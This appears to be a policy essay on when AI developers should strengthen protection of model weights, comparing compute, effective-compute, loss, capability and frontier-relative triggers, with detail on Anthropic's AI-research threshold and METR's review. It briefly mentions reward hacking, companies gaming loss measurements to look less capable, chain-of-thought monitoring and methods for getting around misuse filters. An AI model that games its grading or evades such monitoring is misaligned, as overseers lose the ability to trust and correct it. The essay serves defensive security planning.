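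GPT-4.5 may be the most instructive model in the table for a security planner. Judged by its score, it needed less protection than o3. But a thief able to do large-scale reinforcement learning might have preferred it, since a better base model should end up stronger after the same later training. Pachocki similarly argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, has a similar loss to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158.7, which is 21 points higher and suggests how much GPT-4.5 could still have improved. The two models may differ in ways that loss on a sample of code does not capture, but the gap still suggests that a model's score at release should not be treated as its maximum.

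### Why the measures disagree

In a METR note of 5 December 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. This would fit both these scores and the missing break in the indexes. Loss scores a model on one token at a time. On the indexes, a model can write as much as it needs before it answers, so its score depends on how well it uses long outputs as well as on how good its base model is. Techkoll reports that, according to METR's staff, the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

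On this account, reasoning training in 2024 and 2025 taught OpenAI's models to make good use of long outputs while the base models stayed about the same, and then the base models improved quickly in 2026. The indexes would show no break if gains from long outputs slowed at around the same time, although nobody has shown that they did. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026), supports part of this explanation with evidence that a lower base-model loss goes with better performance by the fine-tuned model when it is not allowed to write out its reasoning. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, someone who steals a base model gets the low loss at once and can teach the model to use long outputs with later training.

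### What a thief could add

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone what a thief would get by stealing them, so open-weight models give the best evidence of what can happen after a theft. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1, built on the same base, less than a month later. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1, the original R1 at 139.7, and an updated R1 from May 2025, also built on that base, at 142.0. Models built on the same pretrained weights thus improved by about 9 points in five months. DeepSeek did this work itself, with full knowledge of the model, and must have begun part of it before V3 came out.

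Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on recent texts that none of the models could have seen in training, adjusted for tokenizer differences, and fitted a linear formula to predict scores on Epoch AI's index from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. Measuring loss on web pages instead of code made little difference.

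This is the closest estimate of how much stolen weights could improve per year, but it may overstate the rate. Ivanov compared newer models with older ones of equal loss and did not retrain the older ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from improvements in the newer base models that loss doesn't measure, and a stolen copy of an older model would lack those improvements. Ivanov also doubts that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

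The gains also need not arrive at an even pace. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each roughly doubled their rate of progress on Epoch AI's index once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Large-scale reasoning training would explain both increases if Anthropic adopted it later. Anyone who stole a base model in early 2024 would not have had this technique then but could have used it a year later, after DeepSeek published its method.

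The developer should therefore protect the weights according to what a thief could get the model to do for as long as the weights remain useful, rather than what the model can do when tested. Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about releasing models, and suggest a safety buffer to cover later enhancements. When estimating what a thief could do, the developer should disregard any training to refuse dangerous requests.

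### How far the argument goes

Stolen weights lose value as public ones catch up, so not every theft should be treated as a theft of the best model that anyone could ever build on those weights. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, scored 146.5 that December, and the intervals for the two scores overlap. A copy of o3 would have given a thief about eight months of advantage in general ability over freely available models, and little advantage after that.

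Further training lengthens that period. Suppose a stolen model starts 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model, and open-weight models gain 13.3 points a year. If the thief leaves the stolen model unchanged, its lead lasts about seven months. If the thief improves it by Ivanov's 6.9 points a year, the lead shrinks by only 6.4 points a year and lasts fifteen months. At the ends of Ivanov's interval for the share, it lasts 11 or 29 months. A planner who ignores later training could therefore underestimate the useful life of stolen weights by half or more.

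How much a stolen model's ageing reduces the danger depends on the harm. If a state steals weights to catch up with American companies, they lose value every month, because the frontier moves about twice as fast as the stolen copy could improve at Ivanov's rate. In hacking, defenders can use newer models to find and fix flaws, which makes an old model less dangerous. Progress at the frontier does much less to reduce the danger from a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon. That theft stops mattering only when the same help is available elsewhere, and the danger would remain even then.

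Thieves also differ in what they can do with the weights. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, the first widely known leak of a strong model, suggests that having the weights is not enough to improve a model much. After the leak, academics fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version into a chatbot, Vicuna. It was easier to talk to, but its general ability had not measurably improved. Epoch AI scores Vicuna at 93.9 and the original at 99.9, with overlapping intervals. DeepSeek gained far more from V3 because it had a skilled team, enough chips and a good method. A thief who wants similar results also has to run a very large model through a huge number of attempts, which few groups could manage.

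A lack of suitable data may be the tightest limit on how much later training can add to some dangerous abilities. Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a computer can check. For hacking, someone who steals the model can set up practice networks and have it attack them repeatedly. Work with pathogens can't be checked as quickly, because an experiment takes days or weeks and may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's advice. Gains on an index made up largely of maths and programming may therefore be a fair guide to how much later training could improve hacking skill, but an overestimate for biology.

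What a thief gains also depends on which copy they take. A finished reasoning model already includes the developer's later training, so even an unskilled thief gets most of its present ability. A pretraining checkpoint or base model needs much more work before it is useful, but further training may improve it more.

Good security changes which of these thieves a developer should plan for. At a low security level, the thief could be a lone amateur who can run the model but not improve it. Anyone who gets past SL3 protection probably works for a state, and state thieves are the most likely to have the chips and engineers for further training. Developers should still consider weaker thieves, who could sell the weights or post them online for others to improve.

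## Can training compute or effective compute serve as the trigger?

A developer can't measure a model's abilities before training it, but it can count the operations it plans to use. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states use this count to decide which models need special attention. A developer could use the same count to decide which models need stronger protection.

### Counting the operations

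To predict one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. This total of six gives the formula 6*ND* for pretraining compute, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct count is therefore 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

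Someone who doesn't know the model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware instead. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and training software might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A cluster of that size draws about 40 megawatts, and a developer would struggle to hide it from its chip supplier or power company.

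The operation count also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. California's law counts every integer or floating-point operation equally, though chips do 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones. The speed-up is usually twofold, but 4.4-fold on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, according to the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov in the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Two equally long runs on the same chips could therefore fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold because one used 8-bit arithmetic and the other 16-bit.

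Regulators accept these quirks because the alternatives come too late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that regulating by ability or risk would be more direct, but notes that people often learn a system's abilities only after training or even deployment. A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry, since only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

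### What the law requires above the line

| Law | Line | Who has duties | Duty to secure weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models above the line, unless they show that the model poses no systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers of models above the line, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | The larger developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights |
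| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much as in California | Much as in California |

Crossing the EU AI Act's compute threshold creates a duty to protect the weights adequately, along with duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. However, the Act doesn't define "adequate" by naming a security level or a type of attacker. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them with fines.

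SB 53 leaves even more to the company. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that crosses the compute threshold with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish a high-level transparency report. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. A large developer could promise weak protection for its weights, provide it, and still comply with the law.

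New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

These laws can apply before a model is finished. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer to include anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. The EU requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross its threshold, and its lawmakers assumed that companies would know this from their compute plans. But if a security measure takes eighteen months to build, a duty that starts with the training run comes more than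 a year too late.

California's rules may change soon. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for the state to set baseline standards itself, with independent checks through training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not yet law. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must also give the legislature its first report on whether to redefine "frontier model", according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* (California Agency Reports).

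### Adjusting for better algorithms

Training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much compute an older method would have needed for the same result.

Chinchilla's recipe can serve as the older method for comparison. Its training run used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and its loss is 1.94 under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. If a developer with a better recipe uses the same compute and reaches a loss of 1.87, the new model's effective compute is 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, because the same law implies that Chinchilla's recipe would need ten times the compute to reach that loss.

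Small errors in the measured loss change the result substantially, because loss falls slowly with compute. If the calculated multiplier is 10, the true multiplier is about 23 when the measured loss is 0.02 too high and about 5 when it is 0.02 too low. Rounding the exponents of the Chinchilla formula was enough to shift its predicted loss by that much.

A model's effective compute also depends on how its performance is measured. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal effective compute when measured by pretraining loss, but o3 has roughly 40 times as much when measured by Epoch AI's index. A company required to report a single figure could justify either one.

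An outsider would find it hard to check an effective compute figure, because that would take the old training recipe's scaling curve, the held-out test text and access to the base model, all of which the developer keeps private. Chips and electricity use are evidence of raw compute only. Effective compute therefore suits a company's internal planning better than a statute, unless an auditor gets access to the data behind the figure.

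### Tests at fixed multiples

Companies used effective compute in their policies, mostly to decide when to test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests of dangerous abilities at every fourfold increase, with a sixfold safety margin. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the interval at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set it at sixfold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also added a test for every three months of progress in fine-tuning, since effective compute measured on a base model would miss that progress.

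If effective compute grows tenfold a year, testing at every twofold increase means a test about every three and a half months. A fourfold interval means one about every seven months, and a sixfold interval one about every nine. The gaps are more worrying within a single run. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and one test falls on day 25. The next fourfold point is day 100, so no test is required during the last three quarters of the run, when the model is most capable. A twofold interval would add a test on day 50.

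These intervals only scheduled the tests, whose results decided how strongly the company had to protect the model. They also depended on a number that measurement error could change by more than the interval itself. In the Chinchilla example, the range from 5 to 23 spans more than a factor of four.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold figure as one definition of a "notably more capable" model, which needed a full assessment. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation also required one. A new version in February 2026 moved to risk reports every three to six months. Google DeepMind dropped its multiple in February 2025 and has since relied on early-warning tests. It sets their alert thresholds low enough to catch a model that might reach a dangerous ability before the next round of tests. OpenAI's 2025 revision refers instead to models the company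 plans to release and to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. All three companies moved away from measured inputs and towards regular intervals or what their models could do.

### The case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the best-known case for legal compute thresholds. They argue that training compute correlates with ability and risk, that companies can quantify it early, and that outsiders can verify it. No other metric they consider has all of these properties. They want the threshold to identify models for notification and testing. They don't claim that compute measures risk well, and they warn against using it alone to choose the safeguards.

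*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar position. It treats ability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as one step further removed, and says compute should not decide high-stakes questions. It does allow a compute threshold to trigger "some precautionary safety measures". Under this approach, plans for a very large run could justify starting work on a secure building, but compute should not decide whether the finished model needs SL3 or SL4.

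Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model that outperformed Falcon 180B, released in 2023. Meta's model used about a fifth as much training compute, by the 6*ND* formula. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

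A training compute threshold can also miss gains in ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines techniques that raise ability with little or no extra training, such as fine-tuning, reusing an existing model and spending more computation on each answer. Caputo (2025) objected in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs drive progress, just as companies were turning to reasoning. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, but its count can't capture methods that need little compute.

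### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic provided a test of both positions in December 2026. When it published its loss curve, it also said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the 10^26 figure includes post-training.

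Small runs were not new for Anthropic. In 2025 it told the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a note that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Surprisingly, most of its models were still below 10^26 a year later. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You at Epoch AI, found that this spending had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, a 10^26 run costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's bill. A company can therefore spend heavily on experiments, data and serving customers while each finished model stays below 10^26.

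Hooker's criticism holds up well against this at the 10^26 threshold. A Claude model below that figure is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. The law probably still covers Anthropic itself. Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more, and guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. But the safety framework that SB 53 requires has to cover only the models above the threshold, and a model just below it might still be worth stealing.

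Part of the reason is that the compute threshold stays fixed while training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns of this, noting that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. The 10^26 FLOP threshold first appeared in a since-revoked US executive order in October 2023. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, training with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would match training with 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that efficiency doubles about every eight months for language models, which would lower the figure to 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

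Heim and Koessler's position is easier to defend at 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with considerably less than 10^26 FLOP can still exceed the European threshold, so that threshold probably covers most of the Claude models in question. Heim and Koessler also expected regulators to update the thresholds. But a lower threshold covers more companies every year as chips get cheaper. When a draft federal bill written by Anthropic and using 10^25 circulated in Congress in October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Covering too many models is tolerable if the law only requires a report. If the same threshold required SL4 security, it could close small companies whose models no state would mount an operation to steal.

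A developer planning its own security has good reason to begin the security measures that take a long time to put in place if its planned training run is unusually large, but a small planned run is not a good reason to delay them. The developer can treat a large run this way because it knows its training methods are at least as good as last year's.

### Loss as a trigger

Effective compute is often a model's loss converted into operations through an old scaling curve, so a rule could use the loss directly. Pachocki proposed something similar in November 2026, after the loss of OpenAI's models had begun to fall much faster than before. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One milestone might be a successor to today's practice of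 reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, though he doesn't know which ones.

This is a proposal to pause development, but the same number could trigger stronger security. Developers can forecast loss before a run and track it during the run, as they can with compute. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which raw compute misses. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks this makes loss a much better basis than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

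The warning time from a loss trigger varies widely with the pace of progress, though. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI's loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68 in under seven weeks, while the same drop took about eleven months at the earlier pace. To get eighteen months' notice of 0.70 at the new pace, a developer would have to set the trigger at about 0.93, and GPT-4o's loss was already below that in 2024.

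Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to a limit based on loss. The first is that such a limit misses the effect of reinforcement learning, since GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, both a limit and a security trigger based on loss would come too late.

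Kaplan's second objection is that a company can manipulate the measurement, for example through the way it arranges training or formats the test. A company facing a limit wants its model to look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so is the loss. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler version, or be unable to tell whether an unusual training objective was a trick or honest research. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

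Even honest companies would get numbers that don't match. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one cuts the file into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and the second model appears to be on the edge of Pachocki's window. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still be using different test data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test set.

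The third objection is that a limit on improving base models would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous path. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, and a model can learn to get them by exploiting flaws in the grading. Lorica adds, from Anthropic's account, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues also worry that someone could leak or steal these unused methods, or that the company could apply them all at once when the limit ends. They favour the proposal on balance because it would slow development and others could add to it later.

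A security requirement would create less of this pressure than a ban, because a developer could cross the threshold by paying for the protection. The objection about reinforcement learning also applies differently when the concern is theft, because a low loss indicates what a thief could still add to a model like GPT-4.5, which a test of its present abilities does not show. According to oaoage, Kaplan himself would combine measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For protecting weights, it makes sense to include loss among these measures and apply the stronger requirement as soon as any of them crosses its threshold.

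## Can capability thresholds or a place at the frontier serve as the trigger?

Compute and loss are only stand-ins for what someone could do with the weights. Most large developers have safety policies that name the dangerous abilities in rules of the form "if a model can do X, security Y must be in place". A simpler kind of rule depends only on whether the model will be among the best in the world.

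### If-then rules

To write an if-then rule, a developer picks a way someone could do great harm with a model, works out what the model would have to contribute, and finds tests for that ability. It then asks who would want to steal such a model and sets the security to stop them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that have not yet reached the frontier, gives examples. If a model can help people make chemical or biological weapons, the developer must protect it against most criminal groups and against insiders. If it can automate AI research, the security must withstand states' top-priority operations, which is SL5 on RAND's scale. For hacking ability, the developer first studies whether the model could do damage out of proportion to its value for defence, and METR sets no fixed level.

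Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, eleven covered the security of model weights, and eight described conditions for halting development.

A rule that bases security requirements on what a model can do lets a developer spend its security budget on dangerous models, rather than on large models that can't do anything dangerous. But a developer planning a training run has to decide what "can" means. The requirement might apply once tests show the ability, once the developer expects it, or for as long as nobody can rule it out. If the protection takes eighteen months to build, this choice can determine whether it is ready in time.

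### Measured, expected or not ruled out

OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR quotes, bases its requirements on measured capability. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have appropriate security controls while it develops the model, and further safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, where a model could for example enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI needs safeguards during development even if it never plans a release. The company's tests are meant to detect when a model reaches these levels, but by then the model's weights already exist and could be stolen.

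Meta also waits for an assessment. If a model has reached the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company stops development and applies measures it set in advance. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind relies on early-warning tests, so in practice it combines measurement with a short forecast.

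Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Anthropic once made a similar promise but dropped it in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into discrete levels. Defining the next tier in advance helps with planning, but it doesn't oblige a company to start building the security that tier would require.

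METR's template for smaller developers takes the strictest reading, requiring security to be in place before the developer makes a model that reaches the threshold. Before each larger run, the developer writes a safety case, an argument from test results, scaling laws and transcripts that the run won't cross any threshold the developer is unprepared for. A third party has to approve it. To show that a model lacks an ability, the developer looks for easier tasks that the ability would require and shows that the model fails them even after a serious effort to get it to succeed, including the kind of fine-tuning a thief might do. If the evidence isn't reasonably strong, the developer assumes the model has the ability.

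Anthropic moved towards this position in October 2024, when it began to require a positive argument that its models were far enough from each threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, without having established that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. It could no longer rule that out. (ASL stands for "AI Safety Level". It is Anthropic's own label for a package of safeguards, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.)

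Eight days before that release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The company reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through someone bypassing the safeguards than through theft. That may well be right, but an if-then rule is a weak constraint if the developer can rewrite the "then" half the week before it applies.

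### Anthropic's AI-research threshold

The best-documented use of an expectation as a trigger is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach it. The first is for Anthropic to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" its models' overall abilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to still faster progress if it continued.

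Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9²). If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times (3³) as efficient, so algorithmic research would have to run at three times its old speed.

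Researchers' productivity has to rise even more, because working faster doesn't give them more chips for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so research speed grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the speed then takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by only about a fifth, so a threshold set at doubled productivity would have applied much earlier than Anthropic's.

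Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost. Such reports deserve caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's previous risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

The threshold is an odd basis for deciding how well to protect weights, because it depends on how fast Anthropic is progressing. Since July 2026 Anthropic has not counted the threshold as crossed when progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. A competitor who stole a model in that situation would still get all of its ability to do research. The exclusion makes sense for Anthropic's purpose, which is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The company revised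 the definition in April and again in July, and concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define precisely.

### How Anthropic came to cross it

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, concludes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of private figures, according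 to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

On November 5, METR published a broader study. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

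- On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the factor was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

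METR also confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR was less sure about "messy" tasks that a program or a model can't easily grade, where the speed-up might be smaller.

Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that reading no longer fitted once the unreleased models were included.

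An estimate of 1.9 is a little short of a doubling. Treating the interval as a probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true factor is above two. On the index alone, a rule that required a measured doubling would not have applied by November, while a rule that covered anything the company couldn't rule out would have applied by August at the latest. But the index was the weaker part of METR's case. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

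Anthropic announced its own decision in filings for its stock-market listing. In the first, on October 26, it warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers where the company's research is heading.

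For security planning, the expectation clause is better than measurement because a company that acts on what it expects can start building protection earlier. By the time a faster trend appears in benchmark scores, the company has already done the research behind it and produced the weights.

The trigger also becomes very hard for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR could not publish some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, and it means that the evidence for this trigger is itself worth stealing. Outsiders can't tell whether the company declared the threshold early, late or at the right time. They also couldn't have told if it had privately expected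 the doubling and kept quiet, although METR's access to internal data made that harder to hide.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends to the industry. Version 3.4 has been in force since July 8, 2026. When Zinner wrote on November 12, the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was the August risk report. Three of the policy's four thresholds are relevant to the theft of weights.

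| What the models can do | Security in Anthropic's own plan | Security recommended to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to make new kinds | At least ASL-3, applied to more kinds of misuse | Roughly SL4 |
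| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Ambitious security research, and monitoring of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

The November announcement concerns the last row. Anthropic plans to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. The rest of the plan mostly concerns other dangers, such as undesirable behaviour by the models. One item was to develop an in-house method that would find ways around the company's misuse filters more effectively than its public bug bounties. Anthropic finished this on October 6, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, but better filters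 don't prevent misuse of a stolen copy of a model.

The plan for this threshold doesn't name a security level. SL4 appears only in the recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own, though it makes some commitments that depend on what competitors do. Under the recommendations, a developer should be able to stop the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so the recommended level could fall if more potential attackers joined such a regime. The recommendation on insiders is stricter than anything in the 2025 standard and extends to the company's chief executive.

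So the expectation clause let Anthropic start earlier but did not specify which protections had to be ready or by when. Research projects can fail, and monitoring may reveal a theft only after the weights are taken. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. The clause would be more useful for another developer's planning if it specified a security level and a date.

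### A place at the frontier

Under a frontier-relative trigger, a developer gives the strongest protection it can provide to any model it expects to match or beat the best existing one, or to come within a set distance of it. This approach doesn't require a list of dangerous abilities.

A frontier rule is much easier to apply before a run than a capability threshold. The developer has to predict only roughly how good the model will be overall, and forecasts of average performance have been more accurate than forecasts of single abilities. The rule also covers abilities that nobody has thought to test, and it protects the weights thieves have most reason to want, because no equivalent is free to download. A company that always trains at the frontier knows years ahead that its next big model will qualify, so it can start on secure buildings and specialized hardware without forecasting the results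 of any particular run.

A model's rank does not measure how dangerous it is. In 2020 the rule would have required the best available protection for GPT-3, although the model could do little harm. A few years from now, the best available protection may fall well short of what the best model needs, and a developer that provided it would still have followed the rule.

The requirement also changes when rivals release better models. Suppose it covers every model within 5 points of the best on Epoch AI's index, and a developer finishes a model that scores 165 when the best scores 163. The cut-off is then 158. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, it passes 165 after six months, and the developer may relax its security, although the model is still just as useful for making a weapon. If the newer models are well guarded, the old one may now be the easiest to steal. Comparing the model with the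 best open-weight one would be better, because only weights that anyone can download reduce what a thief would gain. Rivals also keep some of their best models secret, as Anthropic has with Model 2, so a developer may wrongly believe it is at the frontier, though that mistake leads to more security.

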